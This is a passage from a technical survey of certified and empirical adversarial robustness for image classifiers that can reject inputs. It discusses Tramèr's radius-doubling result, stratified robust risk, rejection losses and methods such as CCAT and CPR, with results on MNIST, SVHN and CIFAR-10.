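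Leino and colleagues proved that their network never accepts two inputs within ε of each other and gives them different labels. During training, ⊥ (the reject output) is never the correct answer, so the network learns to label clean inputs correctly and to keep its scores from changing too fast. The constants that bound how fast the scores change depend only on the weights and can be computed in advance, so certification adds almost no computation. On MNIST, their method certified 63% of digits at ℓ2 radius 1.58. By their theorem, the version with ⊥ is a detector with 63% certified accuracy at radius 3.16.

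*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) applies the same rule to a weaker guarantee: the network returns ⊥ unless it can certify that no other class can enter its top k. This may be enough when an image has several acceptable labels. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (Shumailov et al., 2020) describes a detector whose guarantee depends on the training and test data having the same distribution. Certificates from IBP or Leino's method don't need this assumption, because each applies to one network and one input.

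### Abstention in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also produces classifiers that sometimes abstain, but for a different reason. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any network and define a new classifier that returns whichever label the network gives most often when normally distributed noise is added to the input. If that label has probability p above 1/2 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

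$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, p = 0.84 and σ = 0.5 give a radius of about 0.5.

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so the classifier estimates it by labeling many noisy copies of the input. It abstains when the sample is too small to identify the most common label with the chosen confidence. If 55 of 100 copies get the label "cat", the lead could easily be due to chance, but that is very unlikely if 550 of 1,000 do.

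An abstention here means that the sample was inconclusive, not that the classifier detected an attack. More copies would often resolve it. Abstentions don't count as correct in the certified accuracy. The certificate is probabilistic, since an unlucky sample can overstate p.

A designer can turn a smoothed classifier into a detector by rejecting every input whose certified radius is too small. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at ℓ2 radius 0.5. Rejecting every input that lacks a certificate at that radius would give about 49% certified accuracy with detection at radius 1, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The drawback is that the detector has to label many noisy copies of each input.

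### Certified accuracy at twice the radius

Tramèr compared the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a plain classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained with IBP-CROWN. The detector's certified accuracy is 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, which nearly matches the classifier's at half those radii (39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255). The 37% should be 36.4%, since Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported an error limit of 63.63%.

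At the larger pair of radii, the specially trained detector does no better than one made from the plain classifier by rejecting every input that the classifier can't certify at 8/255. This converted classifier has 33% certified accuracy at 16/255, and its clean accuracy is also 33% because it accepts only certified inputs. The trained detector has a clean accuracy of 33.6% and a certified accuracy of at most 32.1%. At the smaller pair, the trained detector has a higher clean accuracy than the converted classifier, 44.4% compared with 39%.

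The equivalence constrains certified results in only one direction, so the match is less inevitable than it looks. An efficient certificate for a plain classifier at ε/2 gives an equally good detector at ε, so the best certified detectors should never fall below the best certified classifiers at half the radius. The reverse construction gives only a very slow plain classifier, and high certified accuracy from a slow classifier would not be surprising. Tramèr points out that, given unlimited time, one could certify any robust network by checking every point in the ball. Adversarially trained networks already had about 79% robust accuracy against attacks at 4/255, far above the certified 39%. A detector with 60% certified accuracy at 8/255 would therefore imply nothing implausible about plain classifiers.

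The close agreement is probably because both networks were trained on interval bounds, which widen roughly in proportion to the radius in a fixed network. In the toy network, the reject class doubled the certifiable radius for the same reason it doubled the true radius, even though IBP certified only half the true radius both with and without the reject class.

The result for several reject classes, up to 42.5% at 8/255, seems better than the plain classifier's 39% at 4/255. But that result relies on β-CROWN, and some of the verified images may be false rejections. A fair comparison would also use β-CROWN on the plain classifier at 4/255.

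Plain classifiers have also improved. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a network to imitate the features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network while keeping the interval bounds tight. Melis and colleagues imitate the teacher's final scores instead, and report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than imitating features gives. Any such gain at ε/2 carries over to detectors at ε, but the detector may be slow. De Palma notes that recent methods rely on verifiers that split the problem into cases, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers can run such a verifier once on a test set, but a detector would have to run it on every input.

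### Patches

The factor of two takes a different form for adversarial patches, where the attacker may replace everything inside one small region of the image. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker pastes one 2-by-2 patch into the top-left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another into the bottom-right corner. Each patch covers four pixels, but a single square patch containing both must cover all 1,024.

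Tramèr's theorems therefore don't cover patches, but the more general version does. One patch on each of two images can make them identical exactly when two patches could cover every pixel where the images differ. So a plain classifier that withstands one patch corresponds to a detector that withstands two patches of the same size, not one patch twice the size.

Papers on adversarial patches use "certified detection" for a guarantee that the defence returns the true label or rejects the image, and "certified recovery" for a guarantee that it returns the true label. To certify detection, a masking defence makes one copy of the image for each place where the patch could be and covers that place with a blank square. It accepts the image only if the network gives every copy the same label. If every masked copy of a clean image gets the true label, then after an attack the copy whose mask hides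 the whole patch still gets the true label. The defence therefore returns the true label if the other copies agree and rejects the image if they don't.

Recovery needs two masks at a time. Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Given an attacked image, the defence looks for a first mask under which every second mask produces the same label, and returns that label. The mask that hides the patch passes this test. Any other first mask that passes must also give the true label, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The defence PatchCleanser uses a faster procedure based on the same idea.

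At equal patch size, detection by this method certifies at least as many images as recovery, since a network that is right under every pair of masks is also right under each mask alone. Detection also takes less computation. A 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so detection takes 784 masked copies, while recovery may take about 307,000, one for each pair of masks. Larger masks reduce both numbers. But the detector rejects or mislabels every clean image that it can't certify, so its clean accuracy equals its certified accuracy. A recovery defence can label a clean image correctly even if it can't certify it.

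## What if rejecting a slightly perturbed input has a cost?

If a detector must also label slightly altered inputs correctly, rejection gains less than a factor of two, and the gain shrinks as more changes count as slight. Robust risk with detection does not include this requirement, which is why Chen and colleagues objected to it, using the example of the altered speed-limit sign.

They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a method by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples and rejects low-confidence inputs. On MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.4, with pixel values between 0 and 1, it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, an attacker could cause a rejection by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 256 grey levels. This is a worst-case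 result, so it doesn't mean CCAT would reject digits with random noise of that size.

### Rejection losses

A rejection loss ℓ(r) sets the cost, between 0 and 1, of rejecting an input that the attacker has moved a distance r. A wrong label always costs 1. Chen and colleagues study losses that never increase with r, because a small change should leave an input easy to label, while rejection may be the best available answer to a large one. They use two forms, a step and a ramp:

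$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases}1 & r\le\alpha_0\epsilon\\ 0 & r>\alpha_0\epsilon\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \ell(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

Suppose ε is eight levels. A step loss with α₀ = 1/4 penalizes rejecting an input changed by up to two levels as much as mislabeling it, and doesn't penalize rejecting inputs changed by more than that. A ramp loss with t = 1 gives a penalty of 0.75 for rejecting an input changed by two levels, 0.5 for four levels and 0 for eight. With a larger t, the penalty falls faster as the change grows.

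The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks whichever point within the radius costs the detector most:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}c(x')\Big],\qquad c(x')=\begin{cases}0 & f(x')=y\\ \ell(d(x,x')) & f(x')=\bot\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In earlier work, *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) set a flat cost c between 0 and 1/2 for every rejection, whether or not an attacker had altered the input. At 1/2 or more, guessing between two labels would be no worse than rejecting. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) also uses a flat cost. It proves that convex training losses, which are the easiest to minimise, do not reliably lead to the lowest cost of this kind, even for linear classifiers. Under a flat cost, rejecting a clean input is as bad as rejecting one changed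 by one level or by eight.

### One curve for many losses

The right rejection loss depends on the application, and the designer may not know it during training. Chen and colleagues therefore evaluate a detector with the stratified robust risk, which has a parameter α between 0 and 1:

$$R^{\epsilon,\alpha}_{\mathrm{strat}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\exists\,x':\ d(x,x')\le\alpha\epsilon,\ f(x')\ne y\ \ \text{or}\ \ \exists\,x'':\ d(x,x'')\le\epsilon,\ f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\big]$$

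Under the stratified risk s(α), a detector must return the true label within αε of a clean input, and may either do that or reject between αε and ε. At α = 0, the first condition applies only to the clean input itself, so s(α) is the robust risk with detection. At α = 1, a rejection anywhere within ε is an error, so s(α) is the ordinary robust risk. For a given detector, s(α) never falls as α grows.

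Their lemma recovers the total robust loss from this curve. If ℓ never increases, starts at 1 for clean inputs and falls to 0 at distance ε, then

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=-\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,d\ell(\alpha\epsilon)$$

For a step loss, this is simply s(α₀). For a ramp loss, it becomes

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

so with t = 1 the total loss is the area under the curve. The lemma holds because an attacker who can't get a wrong label accepted does best to move the input to the nearest point that the detector rejects. The curve contains the distribution of these nearest distances.

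Here is an invented example with 100 images and a ramp loss with t = 1.

| Images | Worst result for the detector within ε | Cost per image | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wrong label, or a false rejection | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | Rejection, at 0.25ε or more | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 30 | Rejection, at 0.5ε or more | 0.5 | 15 |
| 40 | True label everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The average cost is 42.5/100 = 0.425, which equals the area under the curve. The curve is at 0.2 until α = 0.25, at 0.3 until α = 0.5 and at 0.6 after that, so the area is 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.3 = 0.425. With t = 2, the total loss falls to about 0.33. With a step loss, it is 0.2 if α₀ = 0.1 but 0.6 if α₀ = 0.5.

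CCAT's curve rises almost immediately. On MNIST at radius 0.3, its stratified risk is 0.168 at α = 0, 0.926 at α = 0.05 and 1 at α = 0.1. Its total loss is 0.894 even under a ramp loss with t = 4, which penalizes most rejections only lightly. Chen and colleagues also tested Sheikholeslami's network, which has an extra reject class, but trained it on attacks instead of interval bounds. Its total loss at the same radius was 0.135 under every rejection loss they tried. Its curve must therefore be almost flat, so there were hardly any digits on which it rejected an altered version and avoided a wrong label.

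### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Narrowing the rejection band in Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction can keep rejections away from clean inputs. The detector f_δ rejects every input within δε of a plain classifier g's decision boundary and otherwise returns g's label. Tramèr's construction is the case δ = 1/2.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had already used this rule as a baseline in *Playing it Safe*. They measured each clean input's distance to g's decision boundary, counting the distance as negative if g mislabels the input. If the detector rejects everything within a distance γ of the boundary, its error rate on clean inputs is the share with a distance below γ. An attacker can get a wrong label accepted on at most the share of clean inputs with a distance below ε − γ.

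Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to the stratified risk. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$R^{\epsilon,\alpha}_{\mathrm{strat}}(f_\delta)\le R^{\epsilon'}_{\mathrm{adv}}(g),\qquad \epsilon'=\max(\alpha+\delta,\;1-\delta)\,\epsilon$$

To prove it, suppose that g gives a clean input x its true label y everywhere within ε′. There are two ways in which f_δ could still fail on x:

1. **It rejects or mislabels a point x′ within αε of x.** Every point within δε of x′ is within (α + δ)ε of x, so g labels all of them y. The detector therefore accepts x′ and returns y.
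2. **It accepts a point x″ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label.** Some point m on the straight line between them is within (1 − δ)ε of x and within δε of x″. Since m is so close to x, g labels it y. If the detector accepts x″, then g gives x″ and m the same label, so the detector returns y.

Neither failure is possible, so f_δ can fail only on inputs where g is not robust at ε′. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number.

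In their example, g labels every clean input correctly and no clean input is close to g's boundary. Let ε be eight levels, let every clean image be more than six levels (3ε/4) from the boundary, and set δ = 1/4. The detector then rejects everything within two levels of the boundary. An attacker has to move an image more than four levels to get it rejected. Getting a wrong label accepted takes more than eight levels, because the image has to end up more than two levels past the boundary. The detector's stratified risk is therefore zero for every α up to 1/2, while g alone fails on every image less than eight levels from the boundary.

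The band also increases the loss on some images farther from the boundary. The plain classifier is safe on an image nine levels away, but an attacker can make the detector reject it with a change of seven levels. Under a ramp loss with t = 1, that rejection adds a loss of 1/8. On an image seven levels away, the plain classifier's loss is 1, while the detector's is 3/8 because the attacker can cause a rejection after five levels. The band therefore reduces the loss by 5/8 on the nearer image and increases it by 1/8 on the farther one. It would increase the total loss if there were more than five times as many images at nine levels as at seven.

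### How much of the factor of two remains

The two terms in the theorem, α + δ and 1 − δ, are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, a choice that Chen and colleagues use in their appendix. The plain classifier then has to be robust at the radius

$$\epsilon'=\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\epsilon}{2}$$

At α = 0 this is ε/2, which matches Tramèr's factor of two. At α = 1 it is ε, so the band disappears and rejection gives no advantage.

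A plain classifier that is robust at radius r yields a detector for any two radii that add up to 2r. The detector returns the true label within the smaller radius and never returns a wrong label within the larger one. The table shows possible pairs of radii when r is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| True label guaranteed within | No wrong label within (ε) | Rejects within this distance of the boundary | α | Gain in radius |
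|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/255 | 14/255 | 6/255 | 1/7 | 1.75 |
| 4/255 | 12/255 | 4/255 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 6/255 | 10/255 | 2/255 | 3/5 | 1.25 |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each extra level of guaranteed labelling reduces the radius the detector can withstand by one level. It also narrows the band, so the detector rejects fewer clean inputs.

Adapting Tramèr's detector-to-classifier construction to the stratified risk shows that no detector can improve on this exchange rate. The adapted construction builds a plain classifier g from a detector f as before, except that when f rejects an input z, g searches only within (1 − α)ε/2 of z for a point that f accepts.

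Suppose f meets the stratified requirement on a clean input x with label y, and an attacker moves x to a point z at most (1 + α)ε/2 away. If f accepts z, it returns y, because z is within ε of x. If f rejects z, every point in the search is within

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\epsilon}{2}+\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

of x, so f gives the label y to any of them that it accepts. At least one accepted point exists. The straight line from z to x contains a point that is within (1 − α)ε/2 of z and within αε of x, and f has to accept everything that close to x. So g returns y, and it is robust on x at radius (1 + α)ε/2.

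Write S_α(ε) for the lowest stratified risk that any detector achieves, and P(r), as before, for the lowest robust risk of any plain classifier at radius r. The two constructions together give

$$S_\alpha(\epsilon)=P\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\epsilon}{2}\right)$$

This requires points at the intermediate distances between inputs, which every normed space has. Like Tramèr's theorems, it ignores running time.

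With the two clean inputs on a line, 0 with label A and 4 with label B, the detector has to return A everywhere within αε of 0. An attacker who starts from 4 can reach every point down to 4 − ε, and the detector must not return A at any of them. The two regions therefore can't overlap, so the sum of their radii, αε + ε, has to be less than 4. The detector withstands every radius below 4 at α = 0, below 8/3 at α = 1/2, and below 2 at α = 1, which is the same as for the plain classifier.

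Chen and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, but in a weaker sense. Their example contains two clean inputs with different labels that are only αε/2 apart. Every detector fails on at least one of them, and the plain classifier in the example fails on exactly one, so the two risks are equal. But the plain classifier mislabels that input even without an attack, so its risk is the same at every smaller radius. The example therefore can't show that the radius in the theorem must be as large as (1 + α)ε/2. The example with 0 and 4 does show this, because with any smaller radius the theorem would imply that impossible detectors exist.

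The exchange rate implies that a ban on rejecting very small changes reduces the gain in radius only slightly, to 1.9 at α = 0.05. In the MNIST test at radius 0.4, a detector that correctly labels every input changed by up to 0.02 requires a plain classifier that is robust at 0.21 instead of 0.2. Tramèr's comparison included an MNIST classifier with 94% robust accuracy against attacks at 0.25. If that figure is accurate, rejecting everything within 0.15 of the classifier's boundary would give a detector with at least 94% robust accuracy at 0.4 that also correctly labels those 94% of digits after any change of up to 0.1. Robustness at 0.4 therefore doesn't require CCAT's rejections of tiny changes. Applying the rejection rule exactly would require an impractical exhaustive search around each digit, but Chen and colleagues also trained a defence that approximates the rule.

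Ramp losses have no such simple exchange rate. In the example with inputs at 0 and 4, take a radius ε between 2 and 4. A detector that avoids all wrong labels must reject everything from 4 − ε to ε, so an attacker can cause a rejection by moving either input by a distance of 4 − ε. With t = 1, the total loss is 2 − 4/ε, which is 0.18 at ε = 2.2 and 0.67 at ε = 3. A plain classifier that gives up on one of the two inputs has a total loss of 0.5, so rejection reduces the loss only at radii between 2 and 8/3.

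### When any rejection of an attack is welcome

Laidlaw and Feizi argue that abstaining under attack is acceptable in many applications. A medical diagnosis system can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can avoid an object it is unsure about, stop, or hand over control to a person. This argument shows that rejecting an input is less harmful than acting on a wrong label, but it doesn't show that rejecting is harmless. The step loss has the opposite fault, because it penalizes rejecting a slightly altered sign as much as misreading it.

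The argument for free rejections is stronger when the attacker wants the input accepted. If an impostor alters a photograph to get past a face-recognition lock and the lock stays shut, the attack has failed, however small the alteration was. For such a system α = 0 is the right choice, and the full factor of two is available. The argument is weaker for traffic signs, because the driver needs the sign classified and a saboteur may be satisfied with a rejection.

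Forced rejections can still do harm in large numbers. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe an app store that sends every app to a human reviewer if its malware classifier abstains. If the classifier abstains on a share a of inputs, the average cost per input is

$$c_{\mathrm{total}}=c_{\mathrm{model}}+a\,c_{\mathrm{fallback}}$$

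Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model abstains on 1% of inputs and a person handles those, the average input takes 11 times as long as it would with the model alone. If it abstains on half, the average input takes about 500 times as long. An attacker who causes enough rejections can overwhelm the reviewers and delay legitimate updates. They caused abstentions with hidden triggers planted during training, not with small perturbations, but the same number of abstentions would create the same workload for reviewers.

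These costs depend on the number of rejections, not the size of the perturbations. A reviewer may need as long to check an app that an attacker has barely changed as one with many changes. A flat cost fits this better than a step or a ramp. The argument for a decreasing loss is that a good classifier should label a barely altered sign correctly. Chen and colleagues also leave open the possibility of losses that depend on the input, so that rejecting a stop sign could carry a higher loss than rejecting a parking sign.

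Researchers have not settled on one measure. Palumbo and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the stratified risk, went back to free rejections of altered inputs in their own study. A paper that reports the whole curve leaves the choice to its readers. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of their lemma that covers flat costs too. With p for the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects and that have no accepted wrong label within ε, it gives

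$$L=(1-c)\,\big(s(0)-p\big)+c\,s(1)$$

In the example with 100 images, suppose 5 of the first 20 are false rejections of this kind. With a flat cost of 0.3, the total loss is then 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.285.

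## How should a trained classifier with rejection be tested, and how well do the best ones do?

A fair test of a trained classifier with rejection needs two separate attacks and a fixed limit on false rejections. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the most successful rule simply rejected an input if a small further change altered its label. On colour images, this rule raised robust accuracy with detection by 3 to 11 percentage points over the same network without rejection, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced clean accuracy by about 4 points.

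### Two attacks with opposite aims

Chen and colleagues measure the stratified risk by running two attacks on each image. The inner attack looks for a change within αε that makes the classifier reject the image, and the outer attack looks for a change within ε that makes the classifier accept the image and mislabel it.

If a network rejects low-confidence inputs, the inner attack has to lower the network's confidence in every label, while the outer attack has to raise its confidence in a wrong one. An evaluator who runs only the outer attack measures just one point on the curve, the risk at α = 0.

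Running several attacks finds more failures than running any one of them alone. Laidlaw and Feizi ran six attacks on one of their CIFAR-10 networks. Each attack alone got a wrong label accepted on between 13.5% and 30.1% of images, and together they did so on 35.8%. Some attacks missed failures because their steps were so large that they jumped over narrow gaps between the correctly labelled region and the rejected one.

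Stutz, Hein and Schiele (*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, 2019) found that classifiers designed to reject must be tested with more attacks than classifiers with plain adversarial training. They tested on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 84 runs of several attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, the strongest single run produced a 52.1% error rate, and all the runs together produced 56.0%. Against their method, CCAT, the figures were 23.6% and 39.1%.

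Even those attacks were too weak. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 16/255, CCAT had 38.2% robust accuracy with detection under the main attack from its own paper. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 8.8% by targeting each wrong label in turn and trying several step sizes.

### Fixing the false-rejection rate

A designer can usually prevent more wrong labels by rejecting more inputs, so a comparison is fair only if the methods reject clean inputs at similar rates. Researchers usually set the rejection threshold on held-out clean images so that the network rejects at most a chosen share of those it labels correctly. Papers choose different limits, which makes their results hard to compare. Stutz and colleagues chose 1%, Chen and colleagues chose 1% on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) allows 10%.

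These limits cover only the clean images that a network labels correctly, but it also rejects many that it mislabels. Chen and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network rejected 9.57% of all clean images under the 5% limit. The extra rejections don't change the robust risk with detection, because mislabeled clean images count as errors whether or not the network rejects them.

A strict rejection threshold can make an attack look much harder. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the smallest ℓ∞ change that would fool both their CIFAR-10 classifier and its rejection rule. It was about 2.6 times as large as the change that fooled the classifier alone. But an altered image passed the rule only if it scored above the median training image, a threshold that would reject about half of the training set.

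The area under the ROC curve (AUC) hides the false-rejection rate and doesn't measure how often the classifier is wrong before any rejection. In one of Pang and colleagues' comparisons, Kato and colleagues' ATRO had a higher AUC than Laidlaw and Feizi's method, 0.654 against 0.539. Yet ATRO correctly labelled only 36.0% of the attacked images it accepted, compared with 51.7% for the other method.

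Accuracy on accepted inputs doesn't show how many inputs the classifier rejected. Pang and colleagues report that one of their CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled 48.62% of all images under AutoAttack, and 84.32% of the images it accepted. Their threshold allowed it to reject 5% of the correctly labelled images. If it rejected that many, then of every 100 attacked images, it accepted about 46 with the right label and 9 with a wrong one, and rejected the other 45.

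AutoAttack also returns the original image whenever it fails, so the correctly labelled images in this test were clean and easier to separate from the altered ones. Projected gradient descent always returns an altered image, and under that attack Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks were only about 58% accurate on accepted inputs.

The same measure can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a detector rejects 98 of 100 altered images and mislabels one of the two it accepts, its accuracy on accepted inputs is 50%, although only one of the 100 images was accepted with a wrong label.

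### Training a network to reject

Laidlaw and Feizi's method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains the classifier and its rejection region together. The network has an extra output for ⊥. Apart from a smoothing term, one version of its training loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\lambda\log\big(p_y(\tilde x)+p_\bot(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here x is a clean image with label y, x̃ is an attacked version of it, and p gives the network's probabilities. The first term is small if the network gives the right label a high probability on the clean image. The second is small if, on the attacked image, the network splits its probability between the right label and ⊥, in any proportion. A larger λ gives more weight to resisting attacks.

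On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the CARL network with λ = 4 labelled 54.3% of clean images correctly and rejected 45.3%. Attacks got a wrong label accepted on only 13.9% of images, but the robust risk with detection also counts the rejected clean images, which puts it between 45.7% and 59.2%. Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarially trained network without rejection had a robust risk of 50.9%, so CARL reduced the risk by at most about five points and may have increased it.

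CCAT has no separate output for ⊥. Instead, its training lowers the network's confidence gradually as the attacker's change grows. Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, an attack looks for the change within ε that gives the network the most confidence in a wrong label. If that change has size r, the target probabilities are

$$w\cdot(\text{all on the true label})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{equal for every label}),\qquad w=\Big(1-\frac r\epsilon\Big)^{10}$$

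At r = ε, the target gives every label the same probability. Stutz and colleagues expected the network's confidence to stay low under larger perturbations and other kinds of attack, which would let it reject those inputs too.

The formula explains why, for 99.3% of MNIST digits, CCAT rejected some version changed by at most 0.02. Training used ε = 0.3, so the weight w falls to about 0.5 at r = 0.02. The target probability for the true label is then 0.55, compared with 1 for a clean digit.

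On MNIST at radius 0.4, which is larger than the training radius, CCAT withstood Chen and colleagues' outer attacks on most digits, while an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold failed on every digit. But on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, CCAT had only 27.7% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 47.6% for adversarial training without rejection.

Suppose a network gives its chosen label a probability c above 1/2. The true label then has a probability above 1/2 if the chosen label is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong. The true label's probability would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones, but nobody knows the true label at test time. Pang and colleagues therefore train a second output, A, so that the product cA estimates that probability. They call cA the rectified confidence and reject inputs for which it is low.

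They prove that this works wherever A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ below 1, and c is greater than 1/(2 − ξ).

- If the label is right, the ideal value of A is 1. So A is at least 1 − ξ/2, and cA is greater than 1/2.
- If the label is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most 1 − c. So cA is at most 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is less than 1/2.

With ξ = 0.2, for example, the guarantee covers inputs with confidence above 0.56. But the theorem doesn't cover inputs on which A is inaccurate, and an attacker can search for them. Keeping A accurate throughout the radius is itself a robustness problem, which Pang and colleagues compare to certified classification.

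Rectified confidence had only a small measured gain over ordinary confidence. Under an attack aimed only at the label, it raised accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images from 57.30% to 58.21%. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it reached 48.8% robust accuracy with detection, slightly below the 50.0% for a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network.

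### Rejecting inputs with inconsistent labels

Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), approximates the rule that rejects everything near a decision boundary. It works with any plain network and doesn't change how the network is trained. For an input x, which an attacker may already have altered, CPR proceeds as follows:

1. The network labels x. Call the label y.
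2. Starting from x, CPR moves every entry by a small step η, up or down, in the direction that makes the network less sure of y.
3. If any entry is now more than a distance ε̃ from its value in x, CPR moves it back to that limit. It repeats steps 2 and 3 m times.
4. The network labels the final point. If the label is still y, CPR returns y, and otherwise it returns ⊥.

CPR attacks each input before classifying or rejecting it. Chen and colleagues used ε̃ = 0.1 and 20 steps on MNIST, and ε̃ = 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) and ten steps on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so CPR is many times slower than the network alone.

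To defeat CPR, an adaptive outer attack must find an input that gets a wrong label both before and after CPR's search. The search has no simple derivative, so Chen and colleagues ran it in full but computed gradients as if it left the input unchanged. On SVHN at 8/255, the better CPR network had 71.1% robust accuracy with detection against AutoAttack alone, but the adaptive attack reduced this to 62.9%, so testing only with a standard attack would have overstated CPR's robustness.

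The narrow search radius limits what CPR can gain. If the search were exact, a network robust at ε − ε̃ would yield a detector robust at ε. On CIFAR-10, robustness at 6.6/255 would therefore give robustness with detection at 8/255, about 1.2 times the radius. Doubling the radius to 8/255 would require ε̃ = 4/255, but Laidlaw and Feizi found that a rule of that width rejected 30.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The 5% limit on false rejections thus rules out most of the theoretical gain. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that, in two-class problems, gaining robustness by abstaining always lowers performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses the rejection region.

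### How much rejection adds to robust training

Chen and colleagues trained networks at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, then tested them at these "seen" radii and at larger "unseen" ones, 0.4 and 16/255. For CPR they used base networks trained with standard adversarial training (AT) and with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack. Comparing each base network with and without a rejection rule separates the effect of rejection from the effect of training. The table gives robust accuracy with detection.

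| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Training | No rejection | Confidence threshold | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | AT | 84.7% | 91.6% | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | TRADES | 89.3% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | AT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.4% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | TRADES | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | AT | 45.1% | 46.1% | 55.8% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | TRADES | 52.0% | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | AT | 11.7% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
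| SVHN | 16/255 | TRADES | 12.3% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AT | 47.6% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | TRADES | 48.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | AT | 10.8% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | TRADES | 15.2% | 15.1% | 21.9% |

At 8/255, most of the robustness on colour images comes from training. On CIFAR-10, TRADES training alone provides 48.7 of the 57.1 points, and CPR adds the other 8.4. A confidence threshold would add only 1.3. CPR also reduces the share of clean images that the network labels correctly, from 82.1% to about 78%.

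CPR's gain is close to what the boundary analysis suggests. The TRADES network's accuracy falls by about 4.2 points for each level added to the attacker's radius, so a rejection rule that offsets 1.4 levels should add about 6 points. CPR added 8.4 points at 8/255 and 6.7 at 16/255.

The MNIST result at 0.4 has the same explanation. The base networks are robust at 0.3, where Chen and colleagues trained them, and fail completely at 0.4. CPR's search radius of 0.1 just covers the difference.

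CPR also did well when rejections were penalized. With a step loss at α₀ = 0, which penalizes rejections only of clean inputs, the best CPR model on CIFAR-10 had a total robust loss of 0.429 at the seen radius, against 0.500 for the best other method. At the unseen radius, the losses were 0.781 and 0.849. CPR's losses stayed the same when the penalty also covered perturbations of up to a fifth of the radius, so CPR rarely rejected slightly altered images that it could otherwise classify correctly.

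On MNIST at the seen radius, CPR mostly had higher losses than TRADES with a confidence threshold under ramp losses, which also penalize rejecting larger changes. At t = 2, CPR's best loss was 0.130, against 0.075 for TRADES. CPR's loss was also higher at t = 1 (0.292 against 0.095) and t = 3 (0.078 against 0.068), but lower at t = 4, when the penalty falls fastest. An attacker with the full radius could get a rejection or a wrong label from the TRADES version of CPR on at least 99.6% of digits. Without rejection, the same network would have labelled 89.3% of them correctly, giving a loss of 0.107, which is also lower than CPR's at t = 1 and t = 2.

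The ramp losses are rough estimates because Chen and colleagues measured nothing between α = 0.5 and α = 1 and assumed a straight line between those points. That interval accounts for most of the 0.292. They also trained each model only once and measured robustness on 1,000 images. The differences of about seven points on CIFAR-10 are larger than sampling error would usually produce, but with only one run per model, we can't tell how much they would vary with retraining.

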